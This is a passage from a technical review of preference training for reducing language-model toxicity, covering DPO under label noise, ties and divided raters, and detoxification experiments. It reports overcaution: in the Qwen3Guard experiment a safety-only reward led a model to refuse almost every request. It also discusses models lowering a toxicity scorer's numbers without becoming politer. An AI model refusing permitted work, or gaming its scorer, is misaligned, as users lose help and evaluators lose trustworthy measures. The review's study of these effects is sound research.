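The last column compares the trained model with the reference model. Its figures are large because they apply to whole responses. If both responses are 100 tokens long, a gap of 22 is reached if each token of the advice becomes about 12% more likely and each token of the insult about 10% less likely. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula, in which the odds grow by a factor of $((1-e)/e)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, so a modest change in $e$ has a large effect on the odds.

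Random errors therefore weaken the learned preference without reversing it, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. Systematic errors can reverse it. Suppose a scorer labels 2% of ordinary pairs backwards, but 80% of pairs in which a friendly reply contains swearing and a polite one attacks a minority. If pairs of the second kind make up a tenth of the data, the overall error rate is only about 10%. Yet the best lead on those pairs is −1.39, so the model learns to prefer the attack. More data from the same scorer would make it learn this preference more reliably.

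The derivation also assumes that the model treats all pairs of one kind alike, but a large model can memorise them individually. Most pairs carry a single label, so for each memorised pair $e$ is effectively 0, and the loss keeps falling as the model favours the response labelled as preferred more strongly. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) warn about this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If 80% of people prefer one response, three votes will all favour it about half the time. When they do, the DPO loss is lowest if the model gives the other response a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is. The loss itself sets no limit, though developers can stop training long before that point.

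### Why single wrong labels matter

DPO gives each pair a gradient weight, which determines how strongly the pair moves the model at the next step. The weight is $\sigma(-m)$ for a correct pair and $\sigma(m)$ for a reversed one, where $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the right response. Both weights are 0.5 at the start of training. Once $m$ reaches 2, a correct pair has a weight of 0.12 and a reversed pair has 0.88, so one reversed pair cancels about seven correct ones.

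This weighting makes sense when the labels are accurate, because it concentrates training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. But if some labels are reversed, training concentrates increasingly on those mislabelled pairs.

If 10% of the labels are reversed, there are nine correct pairs for each reversed one. At $m = 2$, the nine correct pairs have a combined weight of 1.07 and the reversed pair has a weight of 0.88, so the lead still grows, but slowly. The two weights are equal at $m = 2.20$. Training is also noisy around this point because each step uses only a small batch. In a batch of 16 pairs at $m = 2$, two reversed pairs are enough to reduce the lead, and about half the batches would contain at least two.

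### A wrong label, a tie and a divided population

So far, $e$ has meant the share of labels that are wrong. The same value can arise in other ways, and the loss does not depend on which one produced it.

A rater who clicks the wrong button when comparing the yeast advice with the insult has made an error, and a developer would want the model to learn the right answer as if $e$ were 0. But if raters have to choose between two equally mild teases, they will choose at random, and $e$ will be 0.5. Neither choice is a mistake, and the best lead is 0, which is what the developer should want.

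People may also sincerely disagree. Perhaps 70% find the brick joke milder than some other remark and 30% find it harsher. Here $e = 0.3$ measures disagreement, and the resulting lead of 0.85 accurately reflects the 70–30 split. "Correcting" it would mean treating nearly a third of the population as wrong. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define a preference probability this way, as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead attributes noisy feedback mostly to outside causes, such as distracted raters or malicious changes to the labels. Both are reasonable starting points, but under the first the minority votes are real preferences, and under the second they are mostly errors.

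A single label gives little help in deciding between them. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider an ideal judge who already knows the true log odds $d$ of the preference and must decide whether one label has been flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common beforehand, the judge's error rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(|d|)}$$

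The error rate is 1% when 99% of people prefer the same response, 30% for a 70–30 split, and 50% for an even split, which is no better than guessing. Wrong labels are therefore easiest to find where the responses are least ambiguous. Luo and colleagues also show that finding every flipped label in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires log odds of about $\log n$ on every pair. For the 24,576 pairs that Lee and colleagues built from GPT-2's output, that is about 10, which means only one person in 25,000 would disagree with the majority on each pair.

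More votes can distinguish a tie from a rater's mistake, since further raters will outvote the mistake but keep splitting on the tie. But they can't distinguish a tie from an evenly divided population. To do that, a developer could ask the same people again after a few weeks. People with a real opinion should mostly repeat their answers, while people who guessed should often change them.

The problem gets worse if different groups disagree about different things. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise labels alone can be insufficient when groups differ systematically and the data don't record who belongs to which group. They suggest richer feedback, such as comparisons of three responses or a third option.

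### What the standard remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to drop doubtful pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 did this, keeping only pairs in which the chosen response was clearly better. This approach assumes that the developer can recognise doubtful pairs and that dropping them loses nothing useful.

Conservative DPO keeps the pairs but smooths their labels. The developer picks a number $\varepsilon$, and the loss treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and backwards with probability $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write it as

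$$\ell_{\text{cons}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

where $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ is the ordinary loss and $m$ is now the lead of whichever response the dataset lists as chosen. The gradient weight becomes $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$. It reaches zero at $m = \log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ and then turns negative, which pulls the model back. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even a memorised wrong label can't push the model further than 2.20 in the wrong direction.

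Smoothing doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels, though. If 10% of the labels are backwards and $\varepsilon$ is also 0.1, training discounts the same errors twice. It settles where $\sigma(m)$ is 0.82, at a lead of 1.52, instead of the 2.20 that plain DPO would reach. Smoothing keeps the lead smaller, which suits ambiguous pairs better than mislabelled ones.

That suggests smoothing some pairs more than others. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, group pairs by how confident the model's prediction is and use a larger $\varepsilon$ in groups where predictions often conflict with the labels. Their method also discounts the preference twice, so by their formula a 90% preference becomes a prediction of 82%, and a 70% preference becomes 58%. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) presents a related method that requires a smaller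 lead on ambiguous pairs.

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the swapped loss where conservative DPO adds it:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The robust DPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels, provided $\varepsilon$ is the true flip rate. For example, at a margin of $m = 2$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a correctly labelled pair gets a gradient weight of 0.244 and a reversed pair gets 1.006. Both weights are larger than in ordinary DPO. Reversed pairs push the model in the wrong direction, but correct pairs are nine times as common, so the average push in the right direction is $0.9 \times 0.244 - 0.1 \times 1.006 = 0.119$. This is the same weight that ordinary DPO would give a correct pair in a dataset with no errors. On the noisy data, ordinary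 DPO's average push is only 0.019.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that the correction needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO would need with clean labels. That factor is 1.6 at a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. They flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO averaged 0.99 on the noisy labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO with clean labels also averaged 0.99. This is strong evidence about wrong labels but not about ambiguous pairs, because the researchers had first removed every pair whose scores differed by 0.1 or less. The advantage was smaller on a real set of assistant dialogues with an unknown flip rate,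 where robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

Robust DPO also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, but flips are probably more common on close calls. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates noise of that kind because it is more realistic. Sincere disagreement causes a worse problem. If annotators split 70–30 and a developer sets $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the formula treats the whole minority as error and the best lead becomes unlimited. The weight on any one pair also never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so training keeps pushing the model towards a wrong label even after the model has memorised it.

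Chen and colleagues instead add a third outcome, a tie. One of their two versions uses Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, in which a response wins with probability $\sigma(m-\alpha)$, loses with probability $\sigma(-m-\alpha)$ and otherwise ties. They set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$, so two equally good responses tie half the time. The loss for a pair labelled a tie is lowest at $m = 0$. At $m = 2$, training on the tie pushes $m$ back towards 0 with a weight of 0.67.

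This treats ties properly, but someone must label them first. Like any other preference label, a tie doesn't show whether either response is toxic.

A bounded target avoids the runaway lead in another way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization, or IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with a squared distance. If $h$ is the difference between the two log ratios, the IPO loss is proportional to

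$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is a gap of 5, even if every label agrees. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are backwards, minimising the average loss gives $h = (1-2e)/(2\tau)$.

The next table compares the gap each method converges to, with $\beta$ and $\tau$ at 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ set to the true flip rate. It assumes that the less toxic response would always win if there were no labelling mistakes.

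| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | unlimited | 22.0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Conservative DPO | unlimited | 15.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Robust DPO | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | undefined |
| IPO | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's bounded target must be large enough to overcome the reference model's initial bias. If the reference model favours an insult by 8 on the log scale, a target of 5 still leaves the insult ahead by 3. A bounded target also doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels. In the film-review test with 40% of labels flipped, IPO averaged 0.82, slightly below ordinary DPO.

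### Newer methods that judge each pair

Recent methods try to identify wrong or tied pairs during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair as possibly correct, flipped or tied. It uses the model's own lead to estimate how plausible each state is, then mixes three losses accordingly: one that follows the label, one that reverses it and one that discourages a large lead in either direction. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the lead carries no information at first. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

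Cho and colleagues measure each pair's lead relative to a running average. If the average lead is 3 and a pair has a lead of 1, the method counts that as evidence against the label, although the model still scores the preferred response higher. So a subtle pair, such as a slightly cold reply and a warm one, could easily be mistaken for a mislabelled one.

Luo and colleagues avoid this by not subtracting the average. They give each pair a reliability weight, where 1 means ordinary DPO, 0.5 means ignoring the pair and 0 means reversing it. When they flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, their model's win rate did not fall as the flips increased, and it beat DPO trained on the unflipped labels. The second result is a little surprising because the method is meant to repair errors. The original labels may have contained mistakes too, or giving awkward pairs less weight may help even when their labels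 are right.

Both methods use the model's predictions to correct its training data. This can work well for scattered mistakes, but it is riskier for toxicity. If most of the labels share a scorer's systematic error, the model will learn that error first and then treat the few correct labels as flipped.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the labels and changed the loss. They used DPO on pairs whose quality ratings differed clearly. For the 7,387 closest pairs, they used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. With Llama 3 8B, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO on all the pairs. Imitating the close pairs also beat dropping them. But the benefit depended on the benchmark and on how many pairs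 were imitated. On Arena-Hard, the method scored 16.6% and plain DPO 20.4%. When they extended imitation to about half of the pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 3.8%.

Imitating the chosen response would be a poor method for toxicity pairs where that response is only the milder of two insults, unless the developer also limits its score, as Arif and colleagues did.

Two papers give seemingly conflicting advice on close pairs because they measure different gaps. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that 20% to 30% of the pairs in popular datasets fail a consistency check against a reward model, and warns that near-ties pull the model in incompatible directions. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps, but its gap comes from comparing an already aligned model with its reference model. A small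 gap there means that the aligned model favours the preferred response little or no more strongly than the reference model does. People may still find the pair easy to judge. For example, a pair containing an insult in unusual words could have a wide gap in toxicity ratings but a small implicit reward gap, and it would be very useful to keep.

### What dropping pairs costs

For ordinary DPO, there is good evidence for dropping ties. When Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to training data for translation and summarisation, ordinary DPO performed worse. Their tie-aware versions of DPO didn't perform worse with the added ties, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

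A model trained only on clear pairs gets no direct signal about close ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of translations that an automatic metric scored almost equally. A model trained with DPO on clear pairs alone nearly always had an extreme preference for one of the two. At $\beta = 0.1$, its leads on the tied pairs averaged only 0.7, but their standard deviation was 13.2. Including ties in ordinary DPO reduced the standard deviation to 4.8, and the Rao–Kupper version reduced it to 1.3.

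An arbitrary preference between two good translations does little harm, but it could matter more when the responses are borderline. A model trained only on obvious insults and obvious courtesy might strongly favour or avoid the brick joke because of an incidental feature, such as its length or the word "you". Chen and colleagues didn't test toxicity, so this is an extrapolation.

Dropping disputed pairs also makes people seem to agree more than they do. Suppose 70% of people find one response milder than another, and a developer asks three people about each such pair and keeps only the unanimous results. All three will favour the first response 34.3% of the time and the second 2.7% of the time, so 93% of the remaining labels favour the first. The best lead rises from 0.85 to 2.54, exactly three times as large, and requiring $k$ unanimous votes would multiply it by $k$. This is an improvement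 if the minority votes were mistakes, but if they were sincere, the model learns to overestimate how much people agree.

Removing some pairs can even change how the model ranks the responses that remain. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three possible responses. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's preference between the other two. The example is about how developers sample responses, but a filter that removes some responses more often than others also changes their shares.

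Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pairs have prompts about everyday matters and 200 have prompts about religion or ethnicity, and a developer drops 10% of the first group and 60% of the second as ambiguous. This leaves 720 pairs in the first group and 80 in the second, so the share about religion or ethnicity falls from 20% to 10%. The developer could restore the original balance by counting each of those 80 pairs 2.25 times. Reweighting wouldn't bring back the borderline responses, though, and the 80 remaining pairs are the ones people found easiest to judge.

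## What training experiments show about the choice of pairs

Few training experiments isolate the effect of a labelling rule. That requires training the same model in the same way on two sets of pairs that differ only in their labels. More often, researchers compare a tuned model with the original, or change the loss and the amount of data along with the labels.

### One set of pairs, several results

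Several research groups have trained models on the pairs that Lee and colleagues built by steering GPT-2 towards toxicity. These groups' results show that a lot can change even when the labels stay the same.

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, and tested it on 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to provoke very toxic text. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3 on Wikipedia articles.

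They also tried an intervention that needs no preference pairs. While the untuned model generated text, they subtracted their toxicity probe's direction from its activations. This lowered the score to 0.245 with a similar rise in perplexity, achieving about 85% of the reduction from DPO. They had also used this probe to steer the rejected continuations towards toxicity, so much of what the model learned from the pairs may have come from the probe's training labels.

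Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on the same English pairs. They tested the models in 17 languages with RTP-LX, the multilingual set of toxic prompts, and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic.

| Model | Weights trained | Before DPO | After DPO |
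|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | all | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | all | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | adapter | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | adapter | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | adapter | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | adapter | 56.8% | 23.2% |

If the 25 continuations were independent, mGPT's rate of toxic continuations would have fallen from about one in 40 to one in 630. The larger models improved less. Li and colleagues think this is because they trained only an adapter in those models, a small set of added weights that made up less than 2% of the total. They also found that a higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent. So the same pairs can give quite different results depending on ordinary training settings.

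mGPT's toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, perhaps because the model represents those languages less like English. The Hindi result is hard to interpret anyway, since Perspective can give abusive Hindi very low scores.

mGPT may also have learned to prefer the style of reference or news text, as well as to avoid abuse. The training prompts came from Wikipedia, and the chosen continuations mostly read like reference or news text. In the sample continuations, one English prompt is a violent threat against gay people. After training, mGPT continues it as if it were a quotation in a news story, ending with "she said, according to the release". It also turns the Spanish version into a news report. Two examples can't settle this, but it is a real possibility because the pairs differ in style as well as toxicity.

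*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) kept the pairs fixed and changed the loss. Its method, REPO, keeps the model's predictions on the nontoxic continuation close to those of the original model, and trains the model's activations until a small classifier can no longer distinguish the toxic continuation from the nontoxic one. On GPT-2 small, average toxicity on the toxic side of the paired data was 0.096 with REPO and 0.151 with DPO. Changing only the loss lowered toxicity by more than a third, which is a good reason to be careful with any experiment that changes the loss and the pairs together.

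### Deliberately wrong labels

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* isolates the effect of wrong labels. The researchers took 500 of the same pairs, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of them, and trained GPT-2 medium with DPO. They measured toxicity with the open scorer Detoxify and averaged three runs. The untuned model had a toxicity score of 48.0%.

| Pairs swapped | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the original improvement that remained |
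|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 57% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 33% |
| 30% | 45.8% | 21% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 51.4% | none; more toxic than before |

As the theory predicts, swapping fewer than half of the labels weakened the preference without reversing it. Swapping 10% of the labels removed 43% of the improvement, even though it reduces the average push towards the nontoxic response by only 20% at the start of training. One likely reason is that swapped pairs gain influence as training continues.

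With 50% of the labels swapped, the model should learn no overall preference, but it became 3.4 percentage points more toxic than the untuned model. Perhaps making some toxic continuations more likely raises toxicity more than making an equal number less likely lowers it.

The same study varied the number of correctly labelled pairs. Toxicity was 46.1% after training on 100 pairs and 37.6% after training on either 500 or 1,000. Removing the 50 swapped pairs in the 10% condition would leave 450 correct ones, and training on those would probably bring toxicity close to 37.6%. Mislabelling 50 pairs therefore seems to raise toxicity much more than leaving them out.

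This is good evidence for removing pairs that are likely to be mislabelled, but not for removing ambiguous ones. Most pairs in the experiment compare ordinary text with text steered towards toxicity, so swapping the labels usually creates an obvious error. Swapping the labels on two mild jokes would probably do much less harm.

The swaps had little effect on the study's own method, ProFS, which edits the model's weights without preference training. Toxicity was 26.8% with no swaps and 28.2% with half the pairs swapped. ProFS finds the main directions in which the activations for the two responses differ, and those directions are the same whichever response is labeled "toxic". It still needs pairs that differ mainly in toxicity.

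Xie, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Learning from Response not Preference*, tested labelling errors on a different task, rewriting toxic comments. In their method, Stackelberg response optimization (SRO), a model paraphrases a comment and an automatic screener labels the paraphrase toxic or nontoxic. If the paraphrase passes, it becomes the chosen response and the original comment becomes the rejected one. If it fails, there is no chosen response, and the loss only makes the failed paraphrase less likely.

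Xie and colleagues simulated a lenient screener by making it label a random share of the paraphrases nontoxic regardless of content, and a strict one by making it label a random share toxic. They then used a separate classifier to measure how many of the final model's rewrites were nontoxic.

| Share of paraphrases given an automatic label | Nontoxic rewrites, lenient screener | Nontoxic rewrites, strict screener |
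|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 86% |
| 10% | 53% | 50% |
| 20% | 48% | 39% |
| 50% | 42% | 35% |
| 70% | 40% | 33% |

Only the screener's labels changed, so this experiment also isolates the effect of labelling errors. The first drop is surprisingly large. Some of the automatic labels would have been right by chance, so the 10% conditions added errors to fewer than 10% of the paraphrases, yet the success rate fell by 33 to 36 percentage points. Going from 10% to 70% lowered it by only another 13 to 17 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that misleading pairs stop the model from converging. They report no variation between runs, so it would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on the exact numbers.

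The 0% condition also contained errors. The screener was 98.6% accurate on its test data, but only about a tenth of the comments in that dataset were toxic. If all its mistakes were missed toxic comments, it would have missed about 13% of the toxic comments.

The strict screener did more damage at every level. It removes good pairs and also trains the model away from good paraphrases. A strict threshold may not always be worse, though, because the automatic labels were random, while a real threshold would mostly affect borderline text.

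### More toxic responses, and where they come from

DivDetox, a method from Zhao and colleagues, produced the largest improvement. It filters responses with two automatic judges and compares each safe response with seven toxic ones. On RealToxicityPrompts with Llama 3 8B, it reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 21.6% to 0.3%, while DPO reduced it to 12.7%.

DivDetox also uses a different loss, weights individual tokens and responses, and trains only some of the model's layers, so the filter doesn't explain the whole difference. The advantage over DPO depends heavily on the model. With GPT-2 Large, DPO reached 2.6% and DivDetox 1.5%. With Pythia 2.8B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, they reached 0.9% and 0.3%. DPO did much worse on the two largest models in the comparison, perhaps more because of training settings than because of the pairs.

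Zhao and colleagues separated some of these factors by training variants of Pythia 1.4B. In the table below, the Perspective columns give each prompt's highest toxicity score, averaged across prompts and multiplied by 100. The Llama Guard columns give the percentage of prompts with at least one response that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe. The HH questions come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and cover a wider range of harms than RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

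| Version | RTP, Perspective | RTP, Llama Guard | HH, Perspective | HH, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 35.3 | 20.4 | 30.1 | 53.0 |
| DPO | 17.1 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 48.1 |
| DivDetox | 9.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 42.7 |
| One toxic response per prompt | 15.3 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 45.0 |
| One general instruction to elicit toxicity | 9.9 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 45.2 |
| Toxic responses from Llama 3 8B | 12.9 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 47.2 |

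Using one toxic response per prompt instead of several raised the first score from 9.6 to 15.3. That is about three-quarters of the gap between DivDetox and DPO, so the number of rejected responses seems to matter more on this measure than the rest of the method.

The last two rows are closer to a test of the data itself, because the training procedure stayed the same. Replacing DivDetox's eleven harm-specific instructions with one general instruction made little difference on RealToxicityPrompts but a larger one on the HH questions. This makes sense, since a model trained on few examples of a kind of harm learns less about avoiding it.

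Toxic responses from other models also worked less well than those from Pythia 1.4B itself. Across four other sources, the first score was between 12.4 and 13.9. Zhao and colleagues argue that each model produces its own kinds of toxic text, so it learns most from its own toxic responses. If they are right, a developer who reuses someone else's pairs should expect a smaller improvement even if every label is correct.

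The experiments didn't vary the cut-offs that define the safe and toxic sets. Moving them from 0.1 and 0.5 to, say, 0.3 and 0.7 might make little difference.

### A classifier or a probe

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* comes close to isolating the effect of the source of the labels. Wehner and Fritz used the same prompts, base model and DPO loss in each condition, and changed only what ranked the responses. The share of toxic responses to 100 held-out comments fell from 23% to 11% when a text classifier ranked the training responses, to 14% when one probe did, and to 15% when ten probes did.

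The results are only limited evidence that the classifier is better. A rate of 11% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and Wehner and Fritz trained each version only once. The same classifier also graded the final responses, which gave an advantage to the model trained on its labels.

The choice also affected how easily probes could detect toxicity inside the model after training. Wehner and Fritz trained new probes on the activations of each tuned model and measured how often they ranked a toxic response above a nontoxic one. The probes did so 77% of the time in models tuned with classifier labels, 93% with labels from one probe and 99% with labels from ten. A developer who wants to keep monitoring a model with probes might accept a slightly smaller reduction in toxicity to get more accurate detection.

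### When the chosen responses are unreliable

*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) argues that people recognise harmful responses more reliably than good ones. Its method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), keeps the responses that people rejected and replaces each chosen response with 11 that the model generates itself. The loss uses the average over those 11, so one bad response has less influence.

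In one experiment, researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety judgements. A reward model then scored how harmful its answers were, with lower scores meaning less harm.

| Training method | Source of chosen responses | Responses in the data | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 1.36 |
| DPO | human labels, one pair per prompt | 28,000 | −1.02 |
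| DPO | human labels, full dataset | 297,000 | −3.16 |
| DPO | the model's own responses | 168,000 | −2.97 |
| D2O | the model's own responses | 168,000 | −4.27 |

Duan and colleagues compare the second and fourth rows and conclude that the human-chosen responses are noisy. But the fourth row also has six times as many responses, and the third row shows that more data helps even when people chose the responses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The last two rows are more informative about the loss because they use the same data.

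D2O also relies on a kind of label, which comes from how a response is produced. It therefore needs a reliable way to produce good responses, although people don't have to identify them. Duan and colleagues got acceptable responses from an untuned model by adding instructions to behave morally. Without those instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09.

Most of this concerns harm in a wide sense, such as advice on stealing, but one sample is about toxicity. When a user asked for something mean, the model trained on the full human dataset replied, "You are not very smart," while the D2O model offered support instead. This is only one example, and a user who asked for an insult might not have minded getting one.

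### General preference data

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used Perspective to score the toxicity of about 100,000 general preference pairs from HH-RLHF. Of the chosen responses, 5.7% scored above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. The average score was 0.13 for chosen responses and 0.18 for rejected ones.

Three Pythia models and Llama 7B were trained on these pairs, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. Toxicity rose slightly after the imitation step and fell again after the second. The overall change was negligible and varied between models.

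Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju attribute this to toxic text in the chosen responses. In their account, the model learns some of that text by imitation, and the second step reduces toxicity because the rejected response is usually the more toxic of the two. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the toxic chosen responses and retraining.

The two percentages also suggest that a model can learn little about toxicity from this dataset. At most 8.6% of the pairs can have a toxic rejected response and a nontoxic chosen one. If toxicity in the two responses were independent, 8.1% of pairs would have only a toxic rejected response and 5.2% would have only a toxic chosen response. The toxic response would then be the chosen one in 39% of the pairs where only one response is toxic. Two responses to the same prompt are probably both toxic more often than independence implies,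 which would lower that figure. If both were toxic in 3% of pairs, for example, it would be about 33%.

When the goal is to reduce toxicity, these act like swapped labels, though they may be correct as judgments of helpfulness, since a rude reply can be the more useful one. In the GPT-2 experiment, swapping 30% of the labels removed most of the improvement and swapping 40% removed all of it. The models, data and training differ too much for a precise comparison, but general preference data may well do little to reduce toxicity.

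*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual toxicity benchmark, found that preference-tuned models were less toxic, but that the choice of tuning method made little difference. Li, Yong and Bach point out that the preference-tuned models it tested were all variants of Llama 2 trained on large, diverse datasets such as HH-RLHF. The small differences between tuning methods don't necessarily conflict with the large effects of REPO and DivDetox, because a better loss may help mainly when the pairs contain a strong signal about toxicity.

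### How training treats the ambiguous responses

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment with an explicit middle label, "Controversial". The Qwen Team used its guard model to reward Qwen3-4B during reinforcement learning, so there were no preference pairs. In the simpler version, a response received a reward of 1 if the guard labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 if it labelled either one unsafe or controversial.

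The model learned to refuse almost everything. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, while its safety rate, as judged by a larger Qwen model, rose from 47.5% to 99.7%. Counting controversial answers as failures may have encouraged the refusals, but a reward that ignores helpfulness would favour them anyway.

A second version added a helpfulness score. Unsafe answers received at most −10 and refusals at most −5, while all other answers received their helpfulness score. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, below its starting level, and the safety rate was 86.5%.

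The formula for this second reward doesn't specify whether a controversial answer counts as unsafe, and the choice could change what the model learns. A controversial answer with a helpfulness score of 2 would earn −10 if it counted as unsafe, which is less than a refusal that earns −5. Otherwise it would earn 2, which is more than the refusal. The Qwen Team didn't train one model each way, so the experiment can't show how much this choice matters.

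DivDetox partly tests another approach, keeping disputed responses but giving them less weight. When Zhao and colleagues removed these weights from Pythia 1.4B's training, the Perspective score on RealToxicityPrompts improved from 9.6 to 8.5, but on the HH questions it worsened from 6.1 to 8.0. They think the version without weights overfitted to RealToxicityPrompts. The differences are small, and the weights also vary among responses that nobody disputes, so this is weak evidence either way.

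Xie and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out of training any responses that can't be ranked. If a paraphrase fails the screener, both it and the original comment are toxic, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show which is worse. SRO trains the model away from the failed paraphrase. A variant that ignored failed paraphrases produced 71% nontoxic rewrites, compared with 86% for SRO. The overall score, which multiplies the nontoxic share by measures of fluency and similarity to the original, fell from 0.66 to 0.51. So responses that can't form a pair may still be worth using. But the screener had labelled these paraphrases toxic, and most may have been obviously so.

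None of these experiments adds or removes only the ambiguous responses. The nearest evidence on close pairs comes from work on translation and general helpfulness. In that work, dropping ties helped ordinary DPO, but training the model to imitate the chosen response in close pairs sometimes worked better than dropping those pairs.

In a simple direct test, a developer could score several responses to each prompt and set aside those between two thresholds, such as 0.3 and 0.7. One model would train without these responses, a second would use them as chosen responses against clearly toxic ones, and a third would use them as rejected responses against clearly nontoxic ones. All three would need the same prompts, loss and number of pairs, and people or scorers that didn't supply the labels should judge the trained models' outputs. The test would also need many more prompts than the 100 in the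 probe experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between toxicity rates of 11% and 14%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,900 prompts per model.

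## What happens when detoxified models are judged again by people or other scorers

Most of the gains in these training experiments are drops in an automatic toxicity score. A lower score may mean that the model has become politer, but it may also mean that the model has learned to avoid harmless text that the scorer flags by mistake, or to answer awkward questions with "I don't know". Telling these explanations apart requires a second judgement, from people or from a scorer not used in training.

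### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular if the scorer that guided the training also grades the result. For example, *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) uses 1 minus the Perspective score as its reinforcement learning reward, then measures the trained model's toxicity with Perspective. Preference tuning can have the same problem. DivDetox used Perspective and Llama Guard 2 both to sort its training responses and to produce its test scores.

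A circular result still shows that training worked on new prompts by the scorer's standard, but not whether that standard was right, because the model was trained on the scorer's mistaken labels as well as its correct ones.

Suppose a scorer flags every insult and any mention of gay people, but never flags a dismissive reply. Given a prompt about weddings, a model writes a warm story about a gay couple in one response and asks why anyone would care in another. The scorer's labels make the story the rejected response and the dismissive reply the chosen one. The table shows how this mistake affects the test, using invented counts for 1,000 responses to new prompts. All the other responses are harmless, and the scorer doesn't flag them.

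| Model | Insults | Friendly mentions of gay people | Dismissive replies | Toxic by the scorer | Toxic by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
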